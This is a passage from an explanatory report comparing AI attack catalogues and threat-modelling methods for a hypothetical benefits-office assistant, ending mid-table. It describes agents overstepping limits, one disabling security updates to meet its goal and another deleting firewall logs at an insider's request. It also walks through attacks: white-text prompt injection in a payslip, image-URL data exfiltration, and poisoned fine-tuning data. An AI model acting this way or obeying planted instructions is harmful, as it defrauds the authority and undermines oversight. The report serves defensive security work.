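Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. The lowest level, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in research. "Demonstrated" is next, and the highest level, "realized", is for techniques used in real attacks. MITRE rates the rug pull as realized.

ATLAS includes case studies that break an attack down into a sequence of techniques. The main advantage of this approach is that it can reveal "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, and blocking one of these could stop several attacks at once. MITRE (2026) looked for chokepoints this way in attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight.

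Batzolis and colleagues argue that ATLAS is more useful for hunting intruders than for assigning responsibility for protections across the lifecycle. They also note that it omits decommissioning, so the authority would need another source for steps such as cancelling a retired assistant's passwords.

### The OWASP lists: ten risks in order

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of ten risks, ranked by importance. Its current AI lists are the Top 10 for language-model applications (2025) and the Top 10 for agentic applications (2026). A small team of developers could read either list in an afternoon, but could hardly do the same with ATLAS.

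The ranking relies heavily on expert judgement. For the first language-model list, in 2023, volunteers proposed threats and reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting. Voters can consider new attacks that nobody has counted yet, but a high rank doesn't show that an attack is frequent or how serious it would be for a benefits office.

*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry on OWASP's 2025 list, covers accidents as well as attacks, because users may inadvertently type something that changes how the model behaves. Suppose an applicant corrects a typing mistake on the form by adding "please ignore the previous figure", and the assistant ignores a figure in the eligibility rules. This is a prompt injection by OWASP's definition, but NIST's catalogue would exclude it because nobody meant any harm.

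### A taxonomy tied to losses

These catalogues are mainly for technical readers. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, argues that they don't help managers and lawyers with financial questions, such as how large a reserve to hold or whether a control is worth its cost. Huwyler reviewed 47 sources and combined their threats into nine domains.

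| Domain | Sub-threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7 | Prompt injection |
| Poisoning | 8 | Someone changes the labels on training data |
| Privacy | 5 | An attacker finds out whether a person's record was in the training data |
| Adversarial | 8 | An altered image misleads a classifier |
| Biases | 5 | A model discriminates through a proxy, such as a postcode |
| Unreliable outputs | 5 | A model invents a source |
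| Drift | 5 | Users change their behaviour, so the model becomes less accurate |
| Supply chain | 5 | A downloaded model is compromised |
| Intellectual property | 5 | A competitor copies the model |

The total is 53, although Huwyler states it as 52 when describing the method. Unlike NIST and MITRE, Huwyler includes failures that involve no attacker, so the authority's unfair refusals would fall under Biases.

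Huwyler links each domain to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. An organisation can then turn a threat into a specific scenario and estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost. A computer uses these estimates to simulate thousands of possible years and adds up the losses in each. The organisation might set aside enough money to cover the losses in 95% of those years.

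Huwyler tested the taxonomy by classifying 133 incidents recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Every incident fitted one of its domains. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%), supply chain for seven (5%) and the other six domains together for the remaining nine.

This is a weak test because broad enough categories will fit almost any incident. Misuse covers any unintended, unethical or malicious use of AI, including deepfakes and disinformation, in which AI is the attacker's tool and not the target. The 61% therefore doesn't show how often people attack AI systems. A harder test would measure how often two people agree when they classify the same incidents separately, but Huwyler reports no such comparison. The paper's method section also contradicts its detailed results. The former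 lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, while the latter rank misuse first and attribute the low count for biases to probable under-reporting.

### How each catalogue would file the payslip

In the earlier example, an applicant hid an instruction in white text on a payslip, telling the assistant to treat the income as zero. All the catalogues cover this attack, but the authority would learn something different from each.

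| Catalogue | Where the attack belongs | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Integrity violation, through direct or indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.018 or NISTAML.015) | How likely the attack is, and how the payment system works |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), then LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), then a technique under Impact | What each success would cost, and who should prevent it |
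| OWASP | Prompt Injection (LLM01) on the 2025 list, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) on the agentic list | How the attack ranks for a benefits office; the 2025 list deals with the assistant's power to pay under a separate entry, Excessive Agency |
| Huwyler | Misuse, prompt injection | The route through a document, and the money lost |

The last gap is surprising in a taxonomy designed for financial estimates. Huwyler describes the business impact of misuse as primarily reputational and legal, but the authority's first loss would be the money it paid to someone who was not entitled to it.

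The closest description is in ATLAS, whose entry on public-facing applications mentions malicious instructions in images, screenshots and invoices, which are similar to a payslip. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS, lists the technique (*Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*) under both Initial Access and Persistence. Persistence is relevant because the payslip stays in the applicant's file, where its hidden text could also mislead a different AI tool that a caseworker uses to summarise the file months later.

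PromptRiskDB shows no mitigations for prompt infiltration, but the general entry on prompt injection has some, such as logging what the model receives. An analyst who read only the entry on prompt infiltration could also underestimate the evidence, because MITRE rates that technique as "demonstrated", while PromptRiskDB shows prompt injection in general as "realized".

The payslip could be classed as either a direct or an indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute direct attacks to the system's main user and indirect attacks to a third party. The applicant is a user of the assistant, which makes the attack direct. But Vassilev and colleagues also define indirect injection by the attacker's control over a resource that the model reads, and the applicant controls the payslip. MITRE's definitions leave the same doubt, because the applicant injects the prompt as a user of the model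 (*Direct*) and does so through a separate data channel (*Indirect*).

The question matters because the authority should respond differently in the two cases. Vassilev and colleagues suggest identity checks and bans for users who carry out direct attacks. The authority knows who uploaded the payslip and can investigate that person. But if a landlord had hidden the text in a tenancy agreement and the tenant had uploaded it without noticing, suspending the tenant's claim would punish someone who had done nothing wrong. The authority would do better to record who wrote the document separately from how it reached the model.

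The entries do not include facts about a particular system, such as that the authority's assistant approves small payments without human review. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine makes this point using four standard security questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. ATLAS and the OWASP lists help with the second question, and the article concludes that a taxonomy alone is insufficient.

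### Inconsistent terms and overlapping entries

Common names for attacks help only if people use them for the same things. Catalogues differ on how to classify jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard its safety restrictions. OWASP counts it as a form of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call it a "direct prompting attack" and reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases in which the user's text is added to instructions with higher authority, such as the developer's. Huwyler lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate sub-threats. Three organisations that each used one of these definitions could therefore count different numbers of prompt injections in the same set of attacks.

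Companies also add their own schemes. CrowdStrike, a security firm, uses one code for how a prompt injection arrives and another for the style of manipulation in its text. This might describe the payslip better than a choice between "direct" and "indirect", but it gives analysts another set of codes to translate.

The catalogues also have internal inconsistencies. In the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, model poisoning has separate codes for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, but indirect prompt injection has the same code under three goals. NISTAML.018 refers to "prompt injection" in the index but "direct prompting attack" in the main text. NIST has acknowledged an error on the first page of the index and plans to correct it in a later revision.

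ATLAS has similar problems. An entry from June 2026 describes how a thief could use a stolen session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in to a website, to reach an AI agent's control panel. MITRE labels the technique as relevant only to predictive AI, so anyone who selected only the techniques labelled for agents would miss it. The entry also refers readers to a technique for stealing cookies but gives the code for "Deploy AI Agent". These are small mistakes in a large catalogue, but software that relies on the labels and codes will repeat them.

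Overlap is more harmful when the entries are used in a calculation. Huwyler lists "tainted open-source models" under Poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" under Supply Chain. If the authority expects to download such a model once in ten years, at a cost of £200,000, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. If two colleagues each enter the threat under a different domain, the calculated loss doubles to £40,000, and the authority may spend too much on this threat and too little on others. To avoid this, it could describe each threat once in its own words and add the codes only as references.

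### Whether the catalogues have kept up with agents

In May 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI agents. They warned that existing frameworks might not fully capture some attacks unique to agents, because catalogues such as OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS "focus on LLM vulnerabilities".

This was already out of date as a description of ATLAS. In September 2025, MITRE had released techniques for agents that it developed with the security company Zenity. In November it added "AI agent clickbait", in which a deceptive web page leads an agent to press a button or copy malicious code. In January 2026 it added a technique for using a victim's own agent to send commands to the victim's systems. OWASP had a separate list for agents, which the agencies included among their recommended resources. Elsewhere in the same guidance,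 they even recommended ATLAS and OWASP's work as up-to-date taxonomies for agents.

The broader warning is still reasonable, because MITRE keeps having to add and revise entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. On 31 July it revised its entry on poisoned data in the sources that an agent's tools consult, a technique it still rates only as "feasible".

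Dates in ATLAS give a rough idea of the delay. On 3 November 2025, Microsoft described malicious software that hid an attacker's commands in ordinary traffic to an AI service. MITRE added the technique on 24 December, about seven weeks later. According to PromptRiskDB, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated on 3 February 2026 that a web page could take control of the OpenClaw agent, and MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw six days later. Applying a catalogue to a new case is probably quicker than writing a new entry, so the two delays aren't strictly comparable. Both are short compared with the wait for a new edition from NIST. Its 2025 catalogue has only a brief section on agents and describes research on their security as being in its early stages. According to its subtitle, Huwyler's catalogue covers agentic AI, but none of its 53 sub-threats mentions agents, their tools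 or their memory.

Updating the catalogues faster will not help with harm that involves no attacker. The agent that switched off security updates to avoid restarts would not qualify for NIST's catalogue, and ATLAS is about adversaries. OWASP's agentic list comes closer, with entries for cascading failures and rogue agents. But an analyst is unlikely to find this problem by going through any list of attacks, because it arises from a particular combination of goal and permissions. To find it, someone has to ask what this agent could do with its access to meet its goal.

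## Building a threat model for one system

To find out what the benefits assistant could do with its access, the authority needs a threat model of the assistant itself. The team that builds it writes down what the system must do, lists what needs protecting, draws how data moves through the system and marks the points where the level of trust changes. At each point, the team asks what could go wrong and chooses controls. When the system changes, the team repeats these steps.

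### Operational requirements

An operational requirement states what a system must do, for whom, how quickly and reliably, or with what authority. The benefits authority might write these for its assistant:

- It reads payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements that applicants upload.
- It deals with each application within two working days, even in January, when applications double.
- It approves payments of up to £200 without a caseworker.
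- It emails applicants from the authority's own address.

Every item on this list affects security. The first lets strangers put text into the model's input. The second rules out having a caseworker read every document beforehand, and means an outage harms people waiting for money. The £200 limit caps the loss from one successful trick, and the email account gives an attacker a way to send out confidential files.

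The requirements also determine how much a weakness matters. Suppose the authority's website has a chatbot that only explains the eligibility rules. It runs on the same model as the assistant, and both may obey an instruction hidden in the text they receive. Someone who hides one in a question to the chatbot gets a silly answer that nobody else sees, but an applicant who hides one in a payslip gets £200. If a hundred applicants do the same, the authority loses £20,000. A team that looked only at the weakness could not distinguish these cases. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* also starts with understanding the use, because summarising a report raises fewer issues than deciding who gets financial credit.

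Starting with requirements leaves open the simplest solution, which is to change one of them. If the authority can get income figures directly from the tax office, the assistant no longer needs to read payslips, so white text on a payslip is no longer a threat. Tenancy agreements would still be a problem. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises rethinking a feature that nobody can defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk by default.

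Microsoft also wants teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. The agent that switched off security updates did so only to meet its requirement to keep the computers running. A limit such as "never change a security setting" would have exposed the conflict before anyone gave the agent the job. The authority might decide that its assistant must never refuse a claim on its own, or pay into a bank account whose details come only from an uploaded document.

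Many projects skip this step. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues interviewed 26 software professionals at 15 companies for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025). Nineteen said that projects usually start without security requirements, and none disagreed. Developers often rely on customers for these requirements, but customers can rarely supply them. One customer "wanted security" for a medical device that had no network connection, but could not describe an attack on it. Only participants in regulated fields, such as cars and banking, reported starting with a well-defined list of requirements.

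### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

Next, the team lists the assets. The authority is unlikely to forget its budget, case files or passwords. Microsoft adds less tangible assets, including users' trust in the system and the integrity of the instructions a model receives. It warns that teams often protect these too little, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. Microsoft gives no figures, but the warning is plausible for a benefits office, where staff would probably notice a stolen password sooner than a gradual change in the kinds of claims the assistant approves.

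The team then draws a data-flow diagram, which has shapes for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows for the data that passes between them. The assistant's diagram would have roughly these arrows:

1. An applicant's file goes from the web form to a document store.
2. Ordinary software extracts the text and puts it into the model's input, next to the developer's instructions and the eligibility rules.
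3. The model writes a payment request, which other software passes to the payments system.
4. The model writes an email to the applicant.
5. The model writes a summary, which a caseworker reads in a web browser.
6. Old applications and decisions go from the case archive into fine-tuning.
7. The original model comes from a public website onto the authority's servers.

The diagram is useful only if it matches the running system, and Microsoft warns against relying on the simplified version in the design documents. The authority may have designed the assistant to read only the current application. If a programmer later lets it look up earlier applications, hidden text in last year's payslip can affect this year's claim, and a diagram copied from the design would not have an arrow from earlier applications to the assistant.

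A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Arrow 1 crosses one because a stranger controls the file. Arrow 3 crosses another because the model's output can move money. The boundary at arrow 2 is easier to overlook because the document store and the model both belong to the authority and may run on the same machine, so a conventional diagram might show no boundary between them. But a sentence that was only evidence in the store can work as an instruction once it is in the model's input. For this reason, Microsoft treats the assembly of the input as a security boundary.

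### The six STRIDE questions

STRIDE, a method that Microsoft developed, gives the team six kinds of threat to look for. The name comes from their initials. Here are the questions for arrows 2 and 3:

| Threat | Question | Document text enters the model's input | Payment request reaches the payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pretend to be someone else? | A thief uses an applicant's login to submit papers in their name | Another program sends requests as if it were the assistant |
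| Tampering | Can someone change data or code without permission? | An intruder alters a payslip in the document store | Someone changes the bank account number on the way |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action because no record proves it? | An applicant denies having uploaded a false payslip | Nobody can tell whether the assistant or a caseworker approved a payment |
| Information disclosure | Can someone see what they should not? | The software adds another applicant's file to the input | Error messages reveal who receives benefits |
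| Denial of service | Can someone stop the system from working? | Someone uploads thousands of enormous files | A flood of small requests delays ordinary payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do more than they have permission to do? | An applicant's text makes the assistant use its power to approve claims | The assistant's account can approve payments above £200 |

Most of these answers lead to familiar controls. The authority can give the assistant its own login to the payments system and record each request with the documents that led to it. The payments system should enforce the £200 limit, because a limit set only in the model's instructions fails if the model doesn't follow them.

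The team can then compare its answers with the catalogues of attacks. The answers also depend on the system's design. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, makes this point by applying STRIDE to several set-ups.

### When data can act as instructions

The white text on the payslip appears in the table under elevation of privilege, but an analyst could easily miss it. The applicant logged in under their own name, nobody altered the file after the upload, and the log shows where the file came from. The payment request comes from the assistant, in the right format and for less than £200. Every check on the list passes, even though the authority pays somebody who is not entitled to the money.

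An analyst who already knows that a language model may follow instructions in a document can classify this attack under STRIDE. The six questions don't supply that knowledge, because the method was developed for software that normally treats a user's text as data. If such software runs the text as a command, a programmer has made a mistake and can usually correct it, but there may be no single mistake to correct when a language model follows a hidden instruction.

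Microsoft also points out that a model can respond differently to the same input. An analyst therefore has to consider a range of behaviour at each arrow. The hidden text may fail in one test and still work on a later payslip.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a STRIDE-based scanner that missed that a query came from a model's tool call. A query that a programmer wrote in advance deserves more trust than one from a model that has just read a stranger's document, even if the two look identical. Leath and Huang are presenting their own tool, so they had a reason to choose an example that makes STRIDE look weak.

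Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, goes further and argues that STRIDE lacks the scope to deal with data poisoning. This seems too strong, because poisoning is a form of tampering, and an analyst who had drawn arrow 6 could find it by asking the second question. But the question doesn't bring out the consequence. A false record in an ordinary database misleads people who look it up, whereas a false record in the fine-tuning data can affect decisions on future applications.

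STRIDE also has no obvious category for an assistant that misreads a genuine payslip, or for a caseworker who stops checking its summaries because they have been right for months. Microsoft calls the caseworker's error overreliance, and wants teams to consider such accidents alongside attacks.

A team could address part of the problem by asking two more questions wherever text reaches a model. Could any of this text work as an instruction? If the model obeyed it, what is the worst it could do with its tools? For arrow 2, the answer to the first question is yes, and answering the second requires looking at arrow 3, so the team would consider the two boundaries together instead of filling in separate columns.

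### Choosing controls and starting again

Microsoft recommends controls that still work when the model misinterprets its input. These include marking outside text as untrusted, giving the model as little access as possible, and requiring a person to approve actions that are risky or impossible to undo. The authority could also cap unreviewed payments at £2,000 a day. A hundred successful payslips sent on the same day would then cost £2,000 instead of £20,000. But in January the cap might hold up honest applicants for longer than two days, and the authority would then have to relax the time limit, raise the cap or find more caseworkers. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter guide, acknowledges that such controls can slow systems and create more work for staff.

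Security teams have long accepted that some risk will remain despite their efforts. Microsoft therefore exaggerates the difference when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove risks completely, whereas threat modelling for AI aims to limit the damage.

The team should repeat the analysis when the assistant gets a new tool, reads a new kind of document or receives a higher payment limit. It should also repeat the analysis for a new version of the model. This is easier to overlook because the diagram doesn't change, but the new version may respond differently to hidden text. The team should also revisit the threat model after an incident. If it had not listed the problem, it can look for the missing arrow or question.

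Controls also need attention at more than one stage. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, divides controls into 15 families and the lifecycle into four stages. Eleven of the families appear in all four stages, because the same control takes a different form in each. For example, the authority would check inputs for altered decisions in the archive before fine-tuning, and for hidden text in payslips once the assistant is in use.

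### Google's framework and the division of responsibility

The authority cannot apply some of these controls itself because another company trained the model. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) deals with this by dividing organisations into model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them. These roles are close to "provider" and "deployer". Google's *Risks* assigns 15 risks to these roles according to who can put the relevant controls in place.

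| Who can act | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators only (4) | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; tampering with the model's code or weights; excessive handling of user data |
| Consumers only (5) | Denial of service; copying a model through its answers; insecure connected software; insecure output; rogue actions |
| Both (6) | Model theft; tampering during deployment; prompt injection; inputs altered to cause errors; disclosure of sensitive data; inference of sensitive data |

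Google's *SAIF Map* counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a creator, even if they are the only ones who use it. All 15 risks therefore apply to the authority, which would be wrong to ignore the first row even if it thought of itself as a customer.

The division is also less clear than the table suggests. Google assigns rogue actions, meaning unintended actions by an agent, to consumers alone. But one of the seven questions in Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is whether the model has built-in safeguards against prompt injection, which depends largely on whoever trained it. Google's list of risks assigns excessive handling of user data to creators, yet its *Controls* includes a measure that only consumers can take, which is to tell users about the risks and give them control over their data. An organisation can use the division to work out what to ask its supplier, but it should still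 consider the other party's risks.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced SAIF 2.0, which adds guidance on agents. Its three principles are that an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. Google's *Focus on Agents* turns these principles into controls: user approval, restricted permissions, and logs of the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. The logging control is new.

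The guidance also includes a map of an agent's parts, from the application that collects its input to the one that displays its answers. The display is easy to forget in a threat model. In the benefits office, hidden text in a payslip could make the model add an image to the caseworker's summary, with the applicant's details in the image's web address. When the caseworker's browser fetched the image, it would send those details to the attacker's server without a click from the caseworker. An analyst would find this only by adding an arrow from the browser to the internet.

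The authority would need to adapt the control on user approval so that the approval comes from a caseworker. Google recommends that users approve any action an agent takes on their behalf, which works well when the user is the person an attack would harm. But the assistant's users include the applicants, and an applicant who hid text in a payslip would approve the payment.

### MAESTRO's layers

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method for agents that Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The analyst divides the system into seven layers:

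| Layer | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The service that applicants and caseworkers use |
| 6. Security and compliance (runs through all the others) | Access rules, data protection and any AI security tools |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that connects the model to email and payments |
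| 2. Data operations | The document store, eligibility rules and case archive |
| 1. Foundation models | The downloaded model |

The analyst goes through a list of threats for each layer, looks for attacks that cross layers, and then takes the usual steps of assessing the risks, choosing controls and monitoring the system. The search for cross-layer attacks is the most useful addition, because a team that fills in a STRIDE table one boundary at a time can easily miss them. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and plants malicious data in layer 2, which then poisons the next update of the model in layer 1. At the authority, the attacker would get into a server, change old decisions and wait for the next fine-tuning.

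None of the seven lists mentions prompt injection by name. It appears only in a later discussion of agent types, as a threat to open-ended conversational agents. An analyst who followed the steps would have to fit the payslip under a broad heading such as "agent goal manipulation". That heading is one of 13 threats in layer 7. Others, such as false reviews and price manipulation in marketplaces for agents, are irrelevant to a benefits office.

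The layers are also changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers in three groups. Anyone who uses layer numbers in a threat model should therefore record which version they come from.

### Inventories of AI components

Both SAIF and MAESTRO assume that a team knows what its system contains. The team can record this in an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the system's models, data sets and software, with the version and origin of each. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* includes a question about whether an organisation has a complete inventory of this kind. If a publisher announces that one version of its model contains a backdoor, the authority can use the inventory to look up whether it has that version and which systems use it, instead of having somebody search the servers.

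An inventory of a system's software needs to record more than component names. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software repository. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and the standard installation program gave priority to the public copy. The malicious package collected usernames and files from the victim's computer and sent them out. An inventory that recorded only the name "torchtriton" would not have shown which of the two packages was installed.

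An inventory should also record where each file came from and its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, the checksum changes. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. Smith and Ingram recommend using checksums or signatures to confirm that a downloaded model is authentic.

An authentic model can still be dangerous. If a publisher unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data and then signed it, the checksum will match and the signature will be valid. The inventory's entry for training data is normally just the publisher's statement, and the authority cannot recover a full list of the training documents from the weights. The authority also cannot be sure that the publisher trained the model from scratch, because the inventory will show another company's model as the starting point only if the publisher disclosed it.

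When the authority fine-tunes the model, it weakens the link to the original, because the new weights have a new checksum. That link then depends mainly on the authority's records. Compressing a model to run on cheaper machines has the same effect. Smith and Ingram also cite research in which the compression itself triggers malicious behaviour. The authority should therefore list the compressed model as a separate component and test it, since that version will handle claims.

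### Who does this, and whether it works

Estimates of how many organisations use threat modelling depend heavily on whom researchers ask. More than 60 organisations contributed to a survey by Threat Modeling Connect, a community for people who do this work. Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* reports that 88% of respondents said STRIDE was part of their company's approach. According to Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?*, most companies produce between 10 and 100 threat models a year, whatever their size. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without knowing how many systems those companies run.

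Hermann and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks, computer science associations and referrals, and got rather different results. Seventeen of their 26 professionals said threat modelling was part of their work, while eight said it was not. Most of those who did it worked informally, and only five, all in regulated fields, mentioned formal methods such as STRIDE. The two studies asked different questions, but much of the difference probably comes from the samples, since people who join a threat-modelling community are unusually likely to use its best-known method.

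For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations in critical sectors. All 13 were directly involved in this work, so the study can describe how threat-modelling teams work but not how common they are.

These studies are about software in general. Only one of the 26 people Hermann and colleagues interviewed listed machine learning as a field of work. Leath and Huang report that the security teams they talk to have AI agents in production but no threat models for them. That is an impression from people with a tool to promote, though it may well be right.

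There is even less evidence on whether threat modelling finds problems in AI systems that other methods miss. For ordinary software, researchers have compared some techniques with each other. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, cites an experiment that compared attack trees with misuse cases, two ways of setting out possible attacks. Such an experiment can show which technique finds more threats, but not whether either finds anything that a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) would have missed. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan for testing whether the diagrams help people judge if a suggested threat is real. In *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent. They built the prototype themselves, so their work shows that the method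 can be used but gives little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

The results may depend more on who does the analysis than on the method. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, concluded that general methods have little practical value without experienced security experts, and that few people understand both security and machine learning. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about typical developers and users. It recommends giving developers ready-made protections, such as a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach) that they could add with a simple command.

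Microsoft, by contrast, regards threat modelling as a job for engineers, designers and product staff as well as security specialists, and Microsoft (2026) recommends that security and engineering teams do it together. The example of the benefits assistant suggests that organisations need both approaches. A sandbox could stop the assistant from running malicious code even if nobody at the authority understood how, but it could not prevent the approval of a false claim, because approving claims is the assistant's job. Caseworkers are the people most likely to recognise a false claim.

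## Finding failures that arise between components

Some harm at the benefits office could happen without any part of the system going wrong. Suppose the assistant approves a payment and waits a minute for the payments system to confirm it. In January the payments system is busy and takes five minutes, so the assistant sends the request again and the applicant gets the money twice. Both parts did what their developers intended. The assistant resends unconfirmed requests because they sometimes get lost, and the payments system pays valid requests. A team that tested each part separately would probably pass both.

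Engineers in other fields know this problem well. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when drivers could not get rental cars off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the devices worked as designed when the ferries carried the parked cars. The handbook also describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to stop the engines as soon as its legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs set off the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

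Studying parts separately works if they operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact only in pairs whose effects an analyst can combine. AI agents rarely meet these conditions. The language model in an agent responds to text from documents, tools and its own earlier steps, and its actions change what it reads next. Testing the model alone therefore gives limited information about how it will behave in the agent.

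*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure with no attacker. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. Its user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. Each tool worked correctly, but the combination disclosed private information.

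### The agencies' guidance on agents

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies issued in May 2026, groups the risks of agents into five classes and gives a hypothetical scenario for each.

| Class | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
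| Design and configuration | Someone sets the system up insecurely | A customer support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up, so an attacker who controls its scheduling component can reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
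| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a fault | Agents keep passing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources, then accept invented results and choose a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents help to approve a payment, and the logs do not show which one made the mistake |

In the procurement scenario, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. Anyone who assessed the minor tool by itself would rate it as low-risk because it has little access of its own, and would miss the danger in what it can cause the agent to do.

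The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its powers for them. The white text on the payslip is another example, since the applicant cannot approve payments but the assistant can. The deletion of the firewall logs is also an example, because the agent had permission to delete them and the insider was outside the IT group that should have controlled their deletion, although the agencies classify this case under behaviour.

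To prevent such misuse, the agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request. This would protect the firewall logs if the check covered the person making the request as well as the agent. It would help the benefits authority less, because the assistant's job is to approve payments for applicants who have no permission to approve them themselves. The authority would have to check the evidence for each claim, for instance against income figures from the tax office.

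The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before automating it. Organisations that do use an agent should increase its access and independence in phases, and reduce them after failures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, last modified in September), repeats the low-risk advice. This advice is probably more cautious than current practice, since according to the guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

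The agencies consider it insufficient to analyse agents one component at a time. They recommend STPA for analysing a planned or existing system, its extension STPA-Sec for security, and CAST for investigating incidents. One of them, the UK's NCSC, had already covered STPA and CAST in slides for its *Safety v Security Workshop* (2019).

### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. Accidents happen when the commands do not keep the system within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

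**The first step is to define losses and hazards.** A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The distinction helps designers concentrate on what they can control. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, engineers can prevent a nuclear plant from releasing radioactive material, but they can't control whether the wind blows it towards a city.

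**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of the controllers with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The analyst also notes what information about the situation each controller needs, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. The assistant's process model includes its record of which claims the authority has already paid.

Here are the first two steps for the assistant's power to approve payments:

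| Part of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Losses | L1: The authority loses public money. L2: A resident in need cannot pay for essentials. |
| Hazards | H1: Money has gone to someone who is not entitled to it (leads to L1 if they spend it before the authority can recover it). H2: A valid claim is still unpaid after two working days (leads to L2 if, for example, the rent is due). |
| Commands | The benefits manager sets the assistant's limits and can suspend it. The assistant tells the payments system to pay. |
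| Feedback | The payments system confirms payments to the assistant. The assistant reports its approvals to the manager. |

The feedback row adds a late confirmation, which a team would not have considered if it had asked the STRIDE questions only at the arrows in the data-flow diagram. None of the diagram's seven arrows ran from the payments system back to the assistant.

**The third step is to find unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the system needs it, or give it when it causes a hazard. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the command has a duration, it may also stop too soon or continue too long. The analyst has to specify the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because a command such as approving a payment is usually correct.

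In step 4, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe command to possible causes, such as missing feedback or a flawed rule, and also asks how a correct command could be carried out wrongly.

In the next table, the authority also lets the assistant approve weekly payments, so that the fourth type applies. The last column belongs to STPA-Sec.

| Type | Unsafe approval | How it could happen by accident | How an attacker could cause it |
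|---|---|---|---|
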